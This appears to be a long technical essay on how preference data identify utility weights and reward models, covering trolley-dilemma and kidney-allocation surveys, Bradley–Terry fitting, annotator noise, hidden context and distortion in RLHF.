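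Among Bigman and Gray's respondents who had to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% saved the women, while 97.9% of those who could also choose equal treatment did so. On the scale of the Moral Machine's average effects, the forced answers give gender an effect of 0.75. That is larger than the website's effect for age, 0.49, although gender had one of the weaker effects there. Part of the reason may be that the people in Bigman and Gray's question differed only in gender. Someone who thinks gender should hardly matter still has to answer, so a faint preference for saving women will decide her choice. In a Moral Machine dilemma, she can decide by who is crossing illegally instead. A logit model fitted to the forced answers would show a utility difference of almost 2 between a woman and a man, even if the preference behind those answers were faint.

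In *Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Awad, Dsouza and colleagues (2020) object that the first two answers contain the word "kill" and the third does not, though "indiscriminately kill children and elderly people" would describe it just as well. They also argue that every dilemma varied at least two factors, so visitors who thought cars should ignore age could have chosen by another factor, and that if millions had done so, the effect of age would have disappeared.

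Bigman and Gray had already tested a less flattering third answer on 843 Americans, that the car should decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature in question. On half of the questions, the share choosing it fell by 16 to 27 percentage points. Even so, 92.6% chose it for gender, 88.8% for fitness and 84.7% for social status. The main exception was obeying the law, where 53.1% wanted the car to spare law-abiding people. The wording affects the answers, but it doesn't account for the result for gender.

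The reply also reports unpublished data from the website. After their 13 dilemmas, visitors could set a slider for each of the nine factors, with equal treatment at the midpoint, and 585,531 of them moved at least one. The preferences for humans, larger groups, the young and people crossing legally remained strong. Equal treatment was the most common setting for gender, fitness and two other factors that had weak effects in the dilemmas. Only social status changed markedly, as visitors had favoured high-status characters in the dilemmas but mostly set the slider to treat everyone equally.

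These data are not fully independent of the dilemmas, because the website started each slider at an estimate based on the visitor's answers to them. About two thirds of these visitors left at least one particular slider where it was, but the results were similar among those who moved each slider.

The two methods still give different results for age. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's participants wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, while the slider settings clearly favoured the young. People may believe, without contradiction, that a child's death is worse and that a car should not select its victims by age. Forced choices can reveal only the first belief.

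### What respondents fill in for themselves

The kidney questions list years of life gained and dependents but not age. A respondent may reasonably assume that a patient who would gain 20 years is younger than one who would gain 10. She may also think that younger patients deserve priority because they have lived fewer years.

Suppose respondents give a weight of 0.06 to each year gained and 0.04 to each year by which a patient is younger, and assume that every extra year gained means the patient is a year younger. The fitted weight on a year gained is then

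0.06 + 0.04 × 1 = 0.10

This weight is the same as in the first section, but 40% of it now reflects a concern for youth. With a weight of 0.50 on dependents, the model implies that a dependent is worth five years. When respondents know the patients are the same age, the correct figure is 8.3 years. The table shows how this affects the choice between patient A, who would gain 20 years, and patient B, who would gain 10 and has one dependent.

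| What respondents know about the patients' ages | Share choosing A |
|---|---|
| Nothing, so they assume A is ten years younger | 62% |
| A and B are the same age | 52% |
| A is ten years older | 43% |

The two-weight model predicts 62% in all three cases. It fits the original survey perfectly, so neither more answers nor a test on held-back questions would reveal the problem. Varying years and dependents independently would not help either, because respondents link years to age themselves, however the questionnaire is designed. Age changes the ratio of the weights, whereas an unlisted factor unrelated to the listed ones would only shrink them.

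A hospital might leave age out of its survey because it considers age an unfair reason to refuse someone a kidney. If it then used the fitted weights, age would still affect its decisions through the weight on years gained. The hospital could list age in the survey and vary it separately from years gained, but respondents might then start guessing about other things, such as why one 70-year-old would gain so much more than another. The interviewee who took work hours as a sign of quality of life made this kind of guess.

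### Which options the survey compares

Luce's formula assumes that the odds between two options don't depend on what other options are available. Economists call this assumption the independence of irrelevant alternatives. Cherapanamjeri and colleagues illustrate how it can fail with an example that Gérard Debreu introduced in 1960. Half of a town's passengers prefer red buses to blue ones, and passengers are evenly divided between the two companies that make the red buses. Passengers therefore split evenly between any two of the buses, as in the previous section's example of the young patient and the two parents. From these even splits, a logit model predicts that each bus gets a third of the passengers when all three are running. That would put two thirds of them on red buses, although half prefer blue.

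A survey that offers only two options per question avoids this error, but it still has to compare some pairs more often than others. The mix of pairs affects only how precise the weights are if the model is right, but it also affects which weights fit best if the model is misspecified, meaning it has the wrong form.

Suppose every respondent cares whether a patient has dependents but not how many, and puts a weight of 0.10 on each year and 1.50 on having dependents. A researcher fits a model that gives every dependent the same weight. Some of her questions about dependents compare a patient who has none with a patient who has one, and the rest compare a patient who has one with a patient who has two. The patients in each pair are otherwise identical. Separate questions establish the weight on years.

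| Share of dependents questions that compare none with one | Fitted value of a dependent |
|---|---|
| 100% | 15 years |
| 75% | 10.4 years |
| 50% | 6.6 years |
| 25% | 3.2 years |
| 0% | 0 years |

All five surveys have the same respondents, with the same values and the same amount of noise, so the researcher's choice of questions determines the result. The Moral Machine's average effects have a similar weakness, because Awad and colleagues average each effect over the mix of dilemmas that the website generates.

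A model can also be misspecified because it gives one set of scores to people who disagree. *Clone-Robust AI Alignment* (Procaccia, Schiffer and Zhang, 2025) shows that listing an option twice can then change which option the model ranks first. In the paper's example, 40% of people rank three options a, b, c, 30% rank them c, a, b, and 30% rank them b, c, a, all with some noise. The table gives the share of answers that favour each option, counting a comparison of an option with itself as an even split.

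| Option | Against a | Against b | Against c | Average | Average with c listed twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| a | 50% | 64% | 45% | 53% | 51% |
| b | 36% | 50% | 64% | 50% | 53% |
| c | 55% | 36% | 50% | 47% | 48% |

When the data cover every pair equally often, the standard fitting method, with a penalty on large scores, ranks options by their average win rate against the others. Option a comes first until the researcher adds a copy of option c. Option b usually beats c and option a usually loses to it, so the copy moves b into first place. This could happen in a kidney survey if the researcher described one kind of patient in two slightly different ways.

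Procaccia and colleagues are mainly concerned with reward models. Language models write many of the responses that people compare, and some of these responses are nearly the same. To show the effect of near-duplicates, the researchers had a language model write descriptions of Paris that focused on food, art or romance. The same model played three types of annotator with different tastes. A reward model trained on 1,000 of these comparisons scored romance highest. They then generated a second dataset that added restaurants, a topic that largely duplicates food, and the reward model trained on it scored art highest.

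They propose giving less weight to options that resemble others in the data. An option's weight is the share of all possible options that are closer to it than to any other option in the data, so two near-copies split roughly the weight that one would have had alone. They prove that with this weighting and enough comparisons of every pair, adding a near-copy hardly changes the scores. In the Paris example, the scores for all three topics stayed about the same. But someone still has to decide what counts as a possible option and how to measure similarity. They also designed the example to show the problem, and they say it does not show how common near-copies are in practice.

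### Imaginary and real choices

Visitors to the Moral Machine choose who dies in hypothetical accidents. Economists call a systematic difference between people's stated and actual choices hypothetical bias. It is hard to measure for moral dilemmas because researchers can't put lives at risk.

*Of Mice, Men, and Trolleys* (Bostyn, Sevenhant and Roets, 2018) compared a real decision with a hypothetical one. Students at Ghent University entered a laboratory with two cages of mice wired to an electroshock machine. An experimenter told them that the five mice in one cage would receive a very painful but non-lethal shock in 20 seconds unless they pressed a button to send it to the single mouse in the other cage. No mouse was shocked. Of the 192 students who faced this decision, 16% did not press the button. Of 83 others who only read a description of the same situation, 34% said they would not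 press it.

In a logit model, the utility advantage of pressing the button is 0.66 for the written version and 1.66 for the real one. The students in the laboratory may have cared more about the number of mice or been less reluctant to act. Or they may have had the same values and answered with less noise. A single question is not enough to estimate the weights separately from the scale of the noise.

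All the students had also rated ten imaginary dilemmas in which sacrificing someone saves more people. Each extra point of approval on a five-point scale multiplied the odds of pressing the imaginary button by 2.14. For the real button the figure was 1.35, which was not statistically significant. The ratings did predict how quickly students pressed the real button, how much they doubted their decision and how uncomfortable they felt. Bostyn and colleagues conclude that hypothetical dilemmas have little predictive value for actual behaviour.

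This conclusion is too strong for the data. One of the four commentaries that Bostyn and Roets (2019) answer in *Should Trolleys Be Scared of Mice?* pointed out that a significant result and a non-significant one need not differ significantly from each other, and these two results don't. Bostyn and Roets accept the point but add that the study was too small to test the difference properly. The reported figures imply that the true multiplier for the real button could plausibly be anywhere between about 0.7 and 2.7, which includes the 2.14 for the imaginary button.

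Other critics questioned the comparison. Colman, Gold and Pulford (2019), in *Comparing Hypothetical and Real-Life Trolley Problems*, note that they had already compared real and hypothetical versions, including in a study where participants' decisions affected how a charity distributed meals to children. They also worry that deception makes participants suspicious, and the students in the mouse study were on average 55% sure that no shock would follow. Bostyn and Roets reply that excluding the most sceptical students did not change the results. They also think that taking away a donated meal differs from causing pain to an animal in the same room, which may explain the studies' different results.

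Later research found a clearer link between hypothetical and real choices. In *Beyond Hypothetical Trolleys*, a 2025 study by Bostyn and others, 794 people chose between letting two volunteers receive a real, painful shock and giving it to a third. According to the abstract, answers to standard hypothetical dilemmas "moderately predict" these decisions, but in *What a real-life 'trolley problem' reveals about morality*, Bostyn calls the connection "only very modest".

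Each participant made the choice twice, and about a third switched the second time, mostly to share the pain fairly. A model with a weight on the number of people hurt would treat these switches as noise because that number had not changed, even though by then some of the volunteers had already suffered and others had not. Participants also mentioned considerations few researchers would have thought to list, such as one participant's feeling that the two people sitting together at least had each other.

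In *Consequential Ethical Dilemmas*, Dickinson (2026) replaced the people on the trolley tracks with other participants' one-dollar bonuses. The 301 participants had answered ordinary trolley dilemmas four to five years earlier, and those answers significantly predicted whose bonuses they destroyed. However, personality traits linked to the hypothetical choices did not show the same links to the real ones. Similarly, in the mouse study, students with more psychopathic traits approved of more imaginary sacrifices but were no more or less likely to press the real button.

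If the aim is to forecast behaviour, a gap between imaginary and real choices counts against the predictive claim. Its implications for the value claim are less clear. Bostyn and colleagues cite a 2012 experiment in which people were more willing to hurt others for money in reality than on paper. A hospital writing a kidney policy might reasonably prefer the answers on paper, since people can know what is right and fail to do it. In *What Is the Right Question for Moral Psychology to Answer?*, Białek, Turpin and Fugelsang (2019) defend hypothetical dilemmas partly on the grounds that most people will never face such a decision but do judge those who have to.

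### Predicting answers to different questions

Testing a model on held-back answers from the same survey can't reveal any of these problems, because those answers share the same answer options, omissions and mix of pairs. A stronger test, in the spirit of Einsiedler's test for theories of risk, is to keep the fitted weights unchanged and predict answers to a survey with new attributes, different wording or real stakes. Reward models need a similar test, since they often score responses unlike those they were trained on.

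The moral-choice studies come close to this test, but none fitted weights to one set of moral questions and used them unchanged to predict the share of people choosing each option in a different set. Most preferences in the Moral Machine held when visitors used sliders instead of judging dilemmas, but the same visitors set the sliders minutes after the dilemmas, from starting positions based on their own answers. Dickinson's participants had years to forget their earlier answers, and the stakes were real, but the study tests whether earlier choices are associated with later ones, not whether the weights stay the same. Agrawal and colleagues predicted the choices of new participants, but only for dilemmas of the same kind.

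The kidney case would allow a fairly inexpensive test. Researchers could fit weights to a survey that lists only years and dependents, then use them to predict how new respondents from the same population would choose when patients' ages are also given. If the new answers implied that all the weights were smaller by the same factor, the most likely explanation would be noisier answers. If only the weight on years fell, the original respondents had probably been inferring age from years. Repeating the original survey with more comparisons between one dependent and two would show whether a single weight per dependent was the right form.

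## What pairwise comparisons tell a reward model

Developers fit reward models to comparisons between pairs of responses, using the same likelihood as the kidney model. If r(x, y) is the score of response y to prompt x, the log-likelihood is the sum, over all comparisons, of

log [1 / (1 + exp(−(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))))]

where y₁ is the response the annotator preferred and y₂ is the other one. The scores enter the likelihood only as differences between responses to the same prompt. This leaves a good deal about them undetermined, however many comparisons the annotators make.

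### A free constant for every prompt

Suppose a reward model gives two answers to a tax question scores of 3 and 1, and two poems about spring scores of 2 and 0. Adding 100 to both tax scores would not change the difference between them, so the likelihood of the observed comparisons would stay the same. A reward model has one such free constant for every prompt, whereas the kidney model has only one in total. Developers can fix the constants by convention, as *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026) explains, or use only the relative scores of responses to the same prompt.

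The constants make no difference when developers use the scores to train a language model, because the model only chooses between responses to the same prompt. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, prove that two reward functions that differ only by a constant for each prompt imply the same preferences and the same optimal trained model. Their method, direct preference optimization, trains the language model on the comparisons without a separate reward model. It relies on the same formula, and *Which Pairs to Compare for LLM Post-Training?* (2026) points out that it leaves the same constants undetermined.

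However, developers also use reward models to select training data, which means comparing the scores of responses to different prompts. In *Poolwise*, Modrzejewski and Radzikowski (2026) trained small reward models on responses that people had rated for helpfulness from 0 to 4, then used each model to pick the top 30% of a large pool. One version learned both the average rating for each prompt and the differences within prompts, and another learned only the differences. The second ranked responses to the same prompt slightly better (76.1% of pairs correct, against 75.3%), but the responses it selected were rated 0.12 points lower on average.

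The constants are not arbitrary in practice, even when the likelihood doesn't determine them. Modrzejewski and Radzikowski took six existing reward models and subtracted from each score the average score of some other responses to the same prompt. This preserved every ranking within a prompt, but lowered the average helpfulness of the selected responses for all six models, by 0.07 to 0.33 points. Three of the six had learned from pairwise comparisons alone, so their constants evidently contained useful information that must have come from how the networks generalize. The likelihood doesn't guarantee that another reward model's constants will contain such information.

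### Responses that no comparison reaches

Comparisons may also leave differences between responses to the same prompt undetermined. If annotators compare only response a with b, and c with d, their choices don't show whether a is better than c. Kaufmann and colleagues note that scores are comparable only between items or features that similar comparisons connect. A reward model still scores every response, because a network can process any text, and the scores for unconnected responses look no different from the rest.

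Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, study this ambiguity for agents that collect rewards as they move through an environment. For several kinds of data, they work out which changes to the reward function would leave even an infinite dataset unchanged. Comparisons do not constrain the rewards for events that cannot happen in the training environment. If developers then use the learned reward function in an environment where very different things happen, the rewards there depend mostly on the learning algorithm's built-in tendencies.

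They consider ambiguity harmless if every reward function that fits the data gives the same result in the intended use. Ambiguity in the constant for each prompt is therefore harmless for training but not for filtering data.

Skalse and colleagues also show that noisy comparisons can reveal more than perfect ones. If annotators never made mistakes, their choices would show only which of two responses has the higher reward. The logistic formula assumes that mistakes become rarer at a known rate as the difference in reward grows, so a 73% majority implies a difference of 1 and an 88% majority a difference of 2. A system needs the sizes of these differences when it has to choose between a safe option and a gamble. But the sizes depend heavily on the formula's assumption about how people make mistakes, and many other kinds of noise would not reveal them.

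This is one reason Rawat warns, as mentioned in the first section, against treating a learned reward as a measure of welfare without explaining what produced the choices and which features of the reward those choices determine. In one of the survey's examples, someone decides whether to keep or replace an engine, which has either low or high mileage. The table compares the true rewards with those implied by direct preference optimization.

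| Mileage and decision | True reward | Implied reward |
|---|---|---|
| Low, keep | 1.00 | 0.24 |
| Low, replace | −0.50 | −1.26 |
| High, keep | 0.20 | 0.30 |
| High, replace | −0.50 | −0.40 |

The implied rewards give the right decision at both mileages. Keeping the engine beats replacing it by 1.5 at low mileage and by 0.7 at high mileage, the same margins as in the true rewards. But anyone who read the last column as welfare would conclude that the owner is slightly better off keeping a worn engine than keeping a newer one.

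### How noise sets the strength of training

Noisier choices shrink the fitted rewards, just as they shrink utility weights, and so noise also affects how far training changes the language model. The penalty for departing from the original model is a weight λ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much the two models' probabilities differ, and training maximizes the average reward minus this penalty. Rafailov and colleagues give the standard solution:

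P(y | x) after training ∝ P(y | x) before training × exp(r(x, y) / λ)

Only the ratio of reward to λ matters, so doubling every reward has the same effect as halving the penalty.

For example, suppose the original model gives a good answer 10% of the time and a poor one 90%, and λ is 1. If annotators prefer the good answer 90% of the time, the fitted reward difference is 2.20. Training then multiplies the odds of the good answer by exp(2.20), or 9, so the trained model gives it half the time. Now suppose the annotators have the same values but answer with twice as much noise. They prefer the good answer 75% of the time, as *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calculates for the same case. The reward difference falls to 1.10, the odds only triple, and the trained model gives the good answer 25% of the time.

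Developers could compensate by setting λ to 0.5. They usually have to choose λ by trial anyway, and real training only approximates the formula. But a single λ can't compensate for noise that varies between topics. If annotators judge jokes reliably but find legal advice hard to check, training will improve the jokes more than the legal advice, even if the annotators care equally about the quality of both.

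Some developers rescale the rewards to a standard deviation of 1. *A Regret Minimization Framework on Preference Learning in Large Language Models* (2026) shows that this amounts to changing the weight of the penalty, and describes how to choose that weight in a principled way as an open problem.

### Estimating how reliable annotators are

Since noise matters this much, several researchers have tried to estimate it together with the rewards. Shejole, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *Finding the Signal in the Spam*, give each annotator s a reliability bₛ between −1 and 1, which multiplies the reward difference:

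P(s prefers y₁ to y₂) = 1 / (1 + exp(−bₛ(r(y₁) − r(y₂))))

Reliability is 1 for an ideal annotator, 0 for one who clicks at random, and −1 for an adversarial annotator, who tends to pick the worse response.

The choices depend only on the product of reliability and reward difference, so the scale of the rewards is again arbitrary. Shejole and colleagues set the average reward to zero and the typical size of the rewards to one by convention. They also add mild penalties that keep the estimates from becoming extreme. The resulting reliabilities show which annotators are more consistent than others, but not how close any of them is to ideal.

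Reversing the sign of every reward and every reliability also leaves the likelihood unchanged, so the comparisons alone can't show whether a dataset comes from nine honest annotators and one adversary or the reverse. Someone has to assume that most annotators are honest, or test them on questions with known answers. Crowd-BT, an earlier model, uses such questions to set its initial reliabilities, but they cost money and may not exist for the task. In experiments by Shejole and colleagues, their method did better than the alternatives without such questions, particularly when many annotators were unreliable.

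The model also assumes that all annotators have the same underlying rewards. A careful annotator who likes short answers could get a negative reliability if the rest of the group likes long ones.

Liu, Lu and Sun (2025), in *Uncertainty Quantification for Large Language Model Reward Learning under Heterogeneous Human Feedback*, instead predict reliability from information about the annotator or the situation. They adapt the scale model of Fiebig and colleagues, in which one number per person multiplies all of her utilities. In a simple version, an annotator's scale might be

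1 + g × years of experience

where g is estimated from the comparisons. The 1 is an assumption, and the method depends on it. Without it, doubling g and halving every reward would imply the same choices. Liu and colleagues accordingly describe a known, nonzero part of the scale as essential for identification. They also assume that the reward is a weighted sum of known features, which in practice come from an existing language model.

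In return, they get confidence intervals for the difference in reward between two responses. A system can use them to pick the response with the highest lower bound instead of the highest estimated reward, which guards against choosing responses that score well by chance. But the intervals are valid only if an annotator's background affects how reliably she recognizes the better response and not which response she considers better. That is a strong assumption for one of the motivating datasets, which has 1,500 participants from 75 countries.

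### Estimating noise from the strength of preferences

Noise may also depend on the prompt, for instance because the request is unclear. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, try to estimate this noise using annotators' statements about how strong each preference is. They turn each statement into a margin, such as 1 for a slight preference and 2 for a clear one. Their model subtracts the margin from the reward difference and divides the result by the prompt's noise.

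Even if the researchers knew every value this calculation produces, they could not always work out the noise. Suppose the margins are 1 for A over B, 1 for B over C and 2 for A over C. These margins add up as reward differences do, so a change in the rewards can offset any change in the noise. If the margin for A over C is 1 instead, they no longer add up. Adding the values for the first two comparisons and subtracting the third then cancels the unknown rewards and leaves a known margin divided by the noise, so the researchers can solve for the noise. Khorasani and colleagues prove that the noise is identifiable exactly when the margins fail to add up.

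A single comparison can never meet this condition, and most prompts in their training data have only one distinct pair of responses, so they pool information across prompts. They don't claim that the result measures annotators' noise, since it may also reflect difficult tasks or errors in the auxiliary models they use. It can still be useful. On one test set, a version that also corrects for response length won 68% of comparisons with ordinary direct preference optimization, as judged by another reward model.

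### Two anchor questions

Another approach is to ask people about single responses as well as pairs. In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) give each response an average reward r and its own spread s, which is large when people's reactions to that response vary a lot. They use the normal curve instead of the logistic one. Comparisons alone don't determine the common scale of r and s.

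Two questions about each response solve the problem, for example whether it is at least acceptable and whether it is good. Let the thresholds for these judgments be t₁ and t₂ on the reward scale. Let z₁ and z₂ be the points on the standard normal curve that correspond to the shares of judgments above each threshold, so that 50% gives 0 and 84% gives 1. Then

s = (t₂ − t₁) / (z₁ − z₂)

r = t₁ + s × z₁

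With thresholds of 0 and 1, a response that 84% of judgments call acceptable and 50% call good has an average reward of 1 and a spread of 1. If 69% call another response acceptable and 50% call it good, z₁ is 0.5, so its average reward is also 1 but its spread is 2, meaning people's reactions to it vary twice as much. If the thresholds mean the same thing for every prompt, the judgments also place responses to different prompts on one scale, which determines the free constants.

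The method assumes that people share an understanding of "acceptable" and "good" and that their reactions follow a bell curve. Preference datasets rarely include judgments of single responses, so Fang and colleagues based the anchor labels in their experiments on scores from other reward models or from language models acting as judges, with thresholds set at particular percentiles. On datasets where annotators often disagreed, the method improved both the reward models and the language models trained with them, but the unit of reward came from another model's scores rather than people's judgments.

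### Close calls and hidden differences

An annotator can be reliable on most pairs and still miss the difference that matters in a particular one. In *Attention Limited Reward Learning*, Xing (2026) distinguishes comparisons that may be hard because the responses are close in value from those that may be hard because a large difference is hidden. For example, two answers to a medical question may be equally clear and friendly, but one gives a dangerous dose. If annotators don't check the dose, they will split about evenly, and a reward model will give the two answers nearly the same score.

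Xing's model borrows from rational inattention, an economic theory in which people gather information only as long as it seems worth the effort. The log-odds that an annotator prefers the first response are

d + a × D

Here D is the difference in value that the annotator would see after considering everything relevant. The attention a is zero or more and is lower when the difference is harder to detect. The default d covers tendencies unrelated to D, such as picking the response on the left. The theory motivates this equation but does not strictly imply it, as Xing acknowledges.

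If attention is the same for every pair and there are no defaults, a reward model recovers the right rewards, apart from their scale. Some defaults are harder to notice because they don't worsen the fit. If annotators favour familiar formats by a fixed amount, the reward model adds that amount to the score of every response in such a format. It can then predict choices perfectly and still rank a worse response above a better one.

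When attention varies from pair to pair, there may be no rewards that reproduce the choices. Xing proves that such rewards exist exactly when the log-odds add up to zero around every closed loop of comparisons. For example, the log-odds of A over B, B over C, and C over A must sum to zero.

### Every majority right, the ranking wrong

In Xing's example, three responses have true values of 2 for A, 1 for B and 0 for C. There are no defaults, and annotators compare each pair equally often. The table uses one of the sizes of effect for which Xing confirms the result. The last column shows the shares implied by the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model.

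| Pair | True difference | Attention | Share choosing the first | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A over C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B over C | 1 | 2.0 | 88% | 75% |

In every pair, most annotators choose the better response. The majorities form a consistent ranking, unlike the circular preferences in the section on measures of fit. Yet the fitted rewards are about 0.98 for A, 1.11 for B and 0 for C, so B ranks first.

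This happens because annotators easily see B's advantage over C but often miss A's advantages. As in the previous section's example of the duplicated option, the model ranks options by their overall win rate, so it places B, which wins 64% of its comparisons, above A, which wins 60%. A reward model trained on such data would favour responses with obvious strengths over responses that are better in ways few annotators notice.

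The fitted rewards here also depend on how often annotators compare each pair. If they compared A with B twice as often as the other pairs, A would rank first. In this example, a developer could also find the right ranking by checking which option wins each pair, but that works only when there are no defaults and annotators have compared enough of the pairs.

More comparisons or a more flexible reward model would not remove the ambiguity. Xing shows that if defaults can take any value for each pair, every possible set of rewards is consistent with every possible set of choices, because the defaults can account for whatever the rewards don't explain. Developers can reduce this problem by limiting how much defaults vary, for instance by randomizing which response appears on the left. But even with no defaults, the only certainty is which option in each pair has the higher reward. The values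 of A, B and C in the example could be 2, 1 and 0, or they could be 100, 1 and 0 if comparisons involving A received less attention.

Low attention also makes comparisons less informative. The number of comparisons needed to tell which of two responses is better grows as the inverse square of the product of attention and the true difference between them. If that product is 0.1, 52.5% of annotators choose the better response, and Xing's bound implies that keeping the chance of error to 5% takes at least 324 comparisons. Halving the attention would quadruple that number. Developers who look for the most informative pairs often choose those on which annotators split evenly, which is a poor strategy if the annotators split because they are missing something.

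### A test on Chatbot Arena

Xing tested the loop condition on votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people see answers from two language models and vote for the better one. The data contain 57,477 contests between 64 models. Xing dropped ties, which made up 31% of the contests, and kept pairs of models with at least 100 remaining votes. This left 32 models, 74 pairs and 15,001 votes.

If a single score for each language model determined its chances against every other, the log-odds of one model beating the next would sum to zero around any loop of models, except for sampling noise. Xing found that even the best-fitting scores left 4.2% of the variation in log-odds unexplained. In 2,000 simulated datasets where a single set of scores generated the votes, the unexplained share averaged 2.5% and exceeded 3.5% one time in twenty. The probability of a share of at least 4.2% was 0.008.

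The departure from the Bradley–Terry model is therefore probably real but small. The best set of scores loses 0.0034 bits of information per vote, or about 0.0013 bits after a rough correction for noise, whereas an even coin toss carries 1 bit. The result held when Xing changed the minimum number of votes per pair to 50 or 200. It weakened to p = 0.06 when Xing counted ties as half a win for each side, and disappeared when Xing also included pairs with fewer votes.

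The test is also weak evidence about attention. The votes come from many people and many prompts, and Xing points out that pooling them can break the loop condition by itself. One model may be better at programming and another at poetry, so their win rates depend on what people ask. The test rejects a single score for each language model. A reward model scores each response to each prompt separately, so the test does not show that reward models fail.

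Xing's analysis of an older experiment gives more direct evidence that people differ in how much a given difference affects their choices. In the experiment, 25 participants judged which of two bars was closer to a target angle. The effect of the same difference on the log-odds varied sixfold between participants, and response times gave information about the size of the difference that single choices did not. However, these participants were judging angles, and nobody has yet measured attention in this way among people who compare AI responses.

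Xing advises developers to be especially suspicious of even splits on pairs where safety is at stake. They could show some of these pairs to new annotators who have more time or the help of a fact-checker. In the medical example, if the split moved from 50% to 90% once annotators knew the correct dose, the first annotators had missed a real difference between the answers. If it stayed at 50%, the answers would more plausibly be close in value, unless the new annotators had missed the problem too.

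## One utility function for people who disagree

Annotators who notice everything relevant may still prefer different responses because they want different things, but a utility model fitted to their pooled answers gives each option a single score.

Suppose a hospital asks people to choose between three new patients, A, B and C. A majority of 60% rank A over B over C, and the other 40% rank B over C over A. Everyone answers consistently. A would win a vote against either B or C by 60% to 40%. If the survey asks about each pair equally often, the best-fitting Bradley–Terry model is the following.

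| Pair | Observed share choosing the first | Fitted share |
|---|---|---|
| A over B | 60% | 42% |
| A over C | 60% | 78% |
| B over C | 100% | 82% |

The fitted scores are 1.55 for B, 1.24 for A and 0 for C, so B comes first although most respondents prefer A.

This happens because maximum likelihood makes each option's total predicted wins equal its total observed wins. A's predicted win rates of 42% and 78%, for example, have the same sum as its observed rates of 60% and 60%. An option with a higher score has a better predicted chance against every rival, so the scores must follow the order of the average win rates, which are 70% for B, 60% for A and 20% for C. Ranking options by average win rate is equivalent to the Borda count, a voting rule in which, with three options, each voter gives 2 points to her first choice, 1 to her second and none to her last. B averages 1.4 points here and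 A averages 1.2.

### Hidden context

Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell (2023), in *Distributional Preference Learning*, prove that this happens whenever "hidden context" affects the comparisons. Hidden context is anything that influences people's answers but is not an input to the reward model, such as the annotator's identity, instructions or carelessness. If the data cover all pairs equally and the model can give each option any score, the fitted model ranks options by Borda count.

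An option's Borda count is the average, across people, of the share of other options it beats in each person's ranking. Someone who ranks an option first because they desperately need it therefore adds no more to its count than someone who narrowly prefers it. In an example from the paper, a company trains a chatbot to advise high school students on college admissions. Most of its customers have high incomes and would slightly rather not read about Pell Grants, a form of aid for low-income students. The reward model learns to favor answers that leave the grants out, even though including them would matter far more to the students who need the information than leaving them out does to the others.

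The Borda ranking matches the ranking by average utility if people's utilities vary independently around the average and in the same way for every option. But we can't tell from comparisons alone whether this condition holds. Both sets of utilities below produce exactly the hospital's survey results if people answer without noise.

| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Majority nearly indifferent between A and B** | | | |
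| Utility for the 60% | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.94 | 0.20 |
| **Majority strongly prefers A** | | | |
| Utility for the 60% | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Utility for the 40% | 0 | 0.2 | 0.1 |
| Average | 0.60 | 0.14 | 0.04 |

B has the highest average utility in the first case, and A does in the second. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that no method can always recover the ranking by average utility from such comparisons, no matter how many there are.

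The Borda count also rewards dishonesty. If just over a third of the hospital's majority pretended to rank C above B, B's average win rate would fall below 60% and A would come first.

To detect hidden context, the researchers propose models that give each response a range of scores. In one version, each response has a bell curve with its own mean μ and spread σ, and

P(a over b) = Φ((μ(a) − μ(b)) / √(σ(a)² + σ(b)²))

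where Φ(z) is the share of a standard bell curve that lies below z. The share of all variation in scores that comes from differences between the responses' means, r², should be lower when hidden context matters more. The researchers tested this on a dataset in which some annotators had judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. The r² was 0.89 for the helpfulness data and 0.77 for the harmlessness data, but only 0.53 for the two combined, although nobody had told the model that the data mixed two objectives.

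The ranges can also make a reward model more cautious. When the researchers gave a standard reward model pairs of responses to "jailbreak" prompts, which are meant to trick a chatbot into giving harmful answers, it scored the harmful response higher 25% of the time. A second version of their model did so 32% of the time, but only 13% when they scored each response by the bottom 1% of its range. This version's accuracy in judging helpfulness was 66%, compared with 68% for the standard model. A wide range is a useful warning, but it could come from either disagreement or noise, because hidden context includes both.

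### How much average utility can be lost

In *Distortion of AI Alignment*, Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025) measure how badly training can serve people on average. They define a method's distortion as the worst-case ratio of the highest achievable average utility to the average utility the method achieves. Utilities run from 0 to 1, and each person chooses by a Bradley–Terry model that multiplies her utilities by β, so a higher β means less noise. At a β of 5, a person picks the better of two options about 62% of the time when their utilities differ by 0.1, and about 99% of the time when they differ by 1.

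Noise can reveal how strong preferences are, as the previous section explained, but not reliably when people disagree. For example, suppose 20% of people give one special option a utility of 1 and all the others 0. The remaining 80% give the special option 0 and all the others 0.1. With β at 5, every pair splits almost exactly 50 to 50. The special option has an average utility of 0.20 and the others 0.08, but nothing in the pooled shares sets it apart. If each person answers only one question and there are many options, no method can guarantee a distortion below

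(β/2) × (1 + e^−β) / (1 − e^−β)

which is about 2.5 when β is 5. Several answers per person could reveal which preferences go together, but the bound still holds for many standard voting rules, including Borda.

RLHF can do much worse because of the penalty that keeps the trained language model close to the original. A small version of the paper's construction has three responses and the same β of 5.

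| | a | b | c |
|---|---|---|---|
| Utility for 97% of people | 0.2 | 0 | 1 |
| Utility for 3% of people | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| Average | 0.19 | 0.03 | 0.97 |

Response c is clearly the best, but suppose the original model almost never produces it and the penalty prevents training from changing that, which leaves a and b as the only options. People would choose a over b 71% of the time. But if they compare each of these with c 150 times as often as they compare a with b, the scores depend mainly on the comparisons with c. Response b beats c 3.6% of the time and a beats c 3.2% of the time, so b gets the higher score, and training favours b even though its average utility is less than a sixth of a's. Gölz and colleagues show that in such cases RLHF's distortion can grow exponentially with β.

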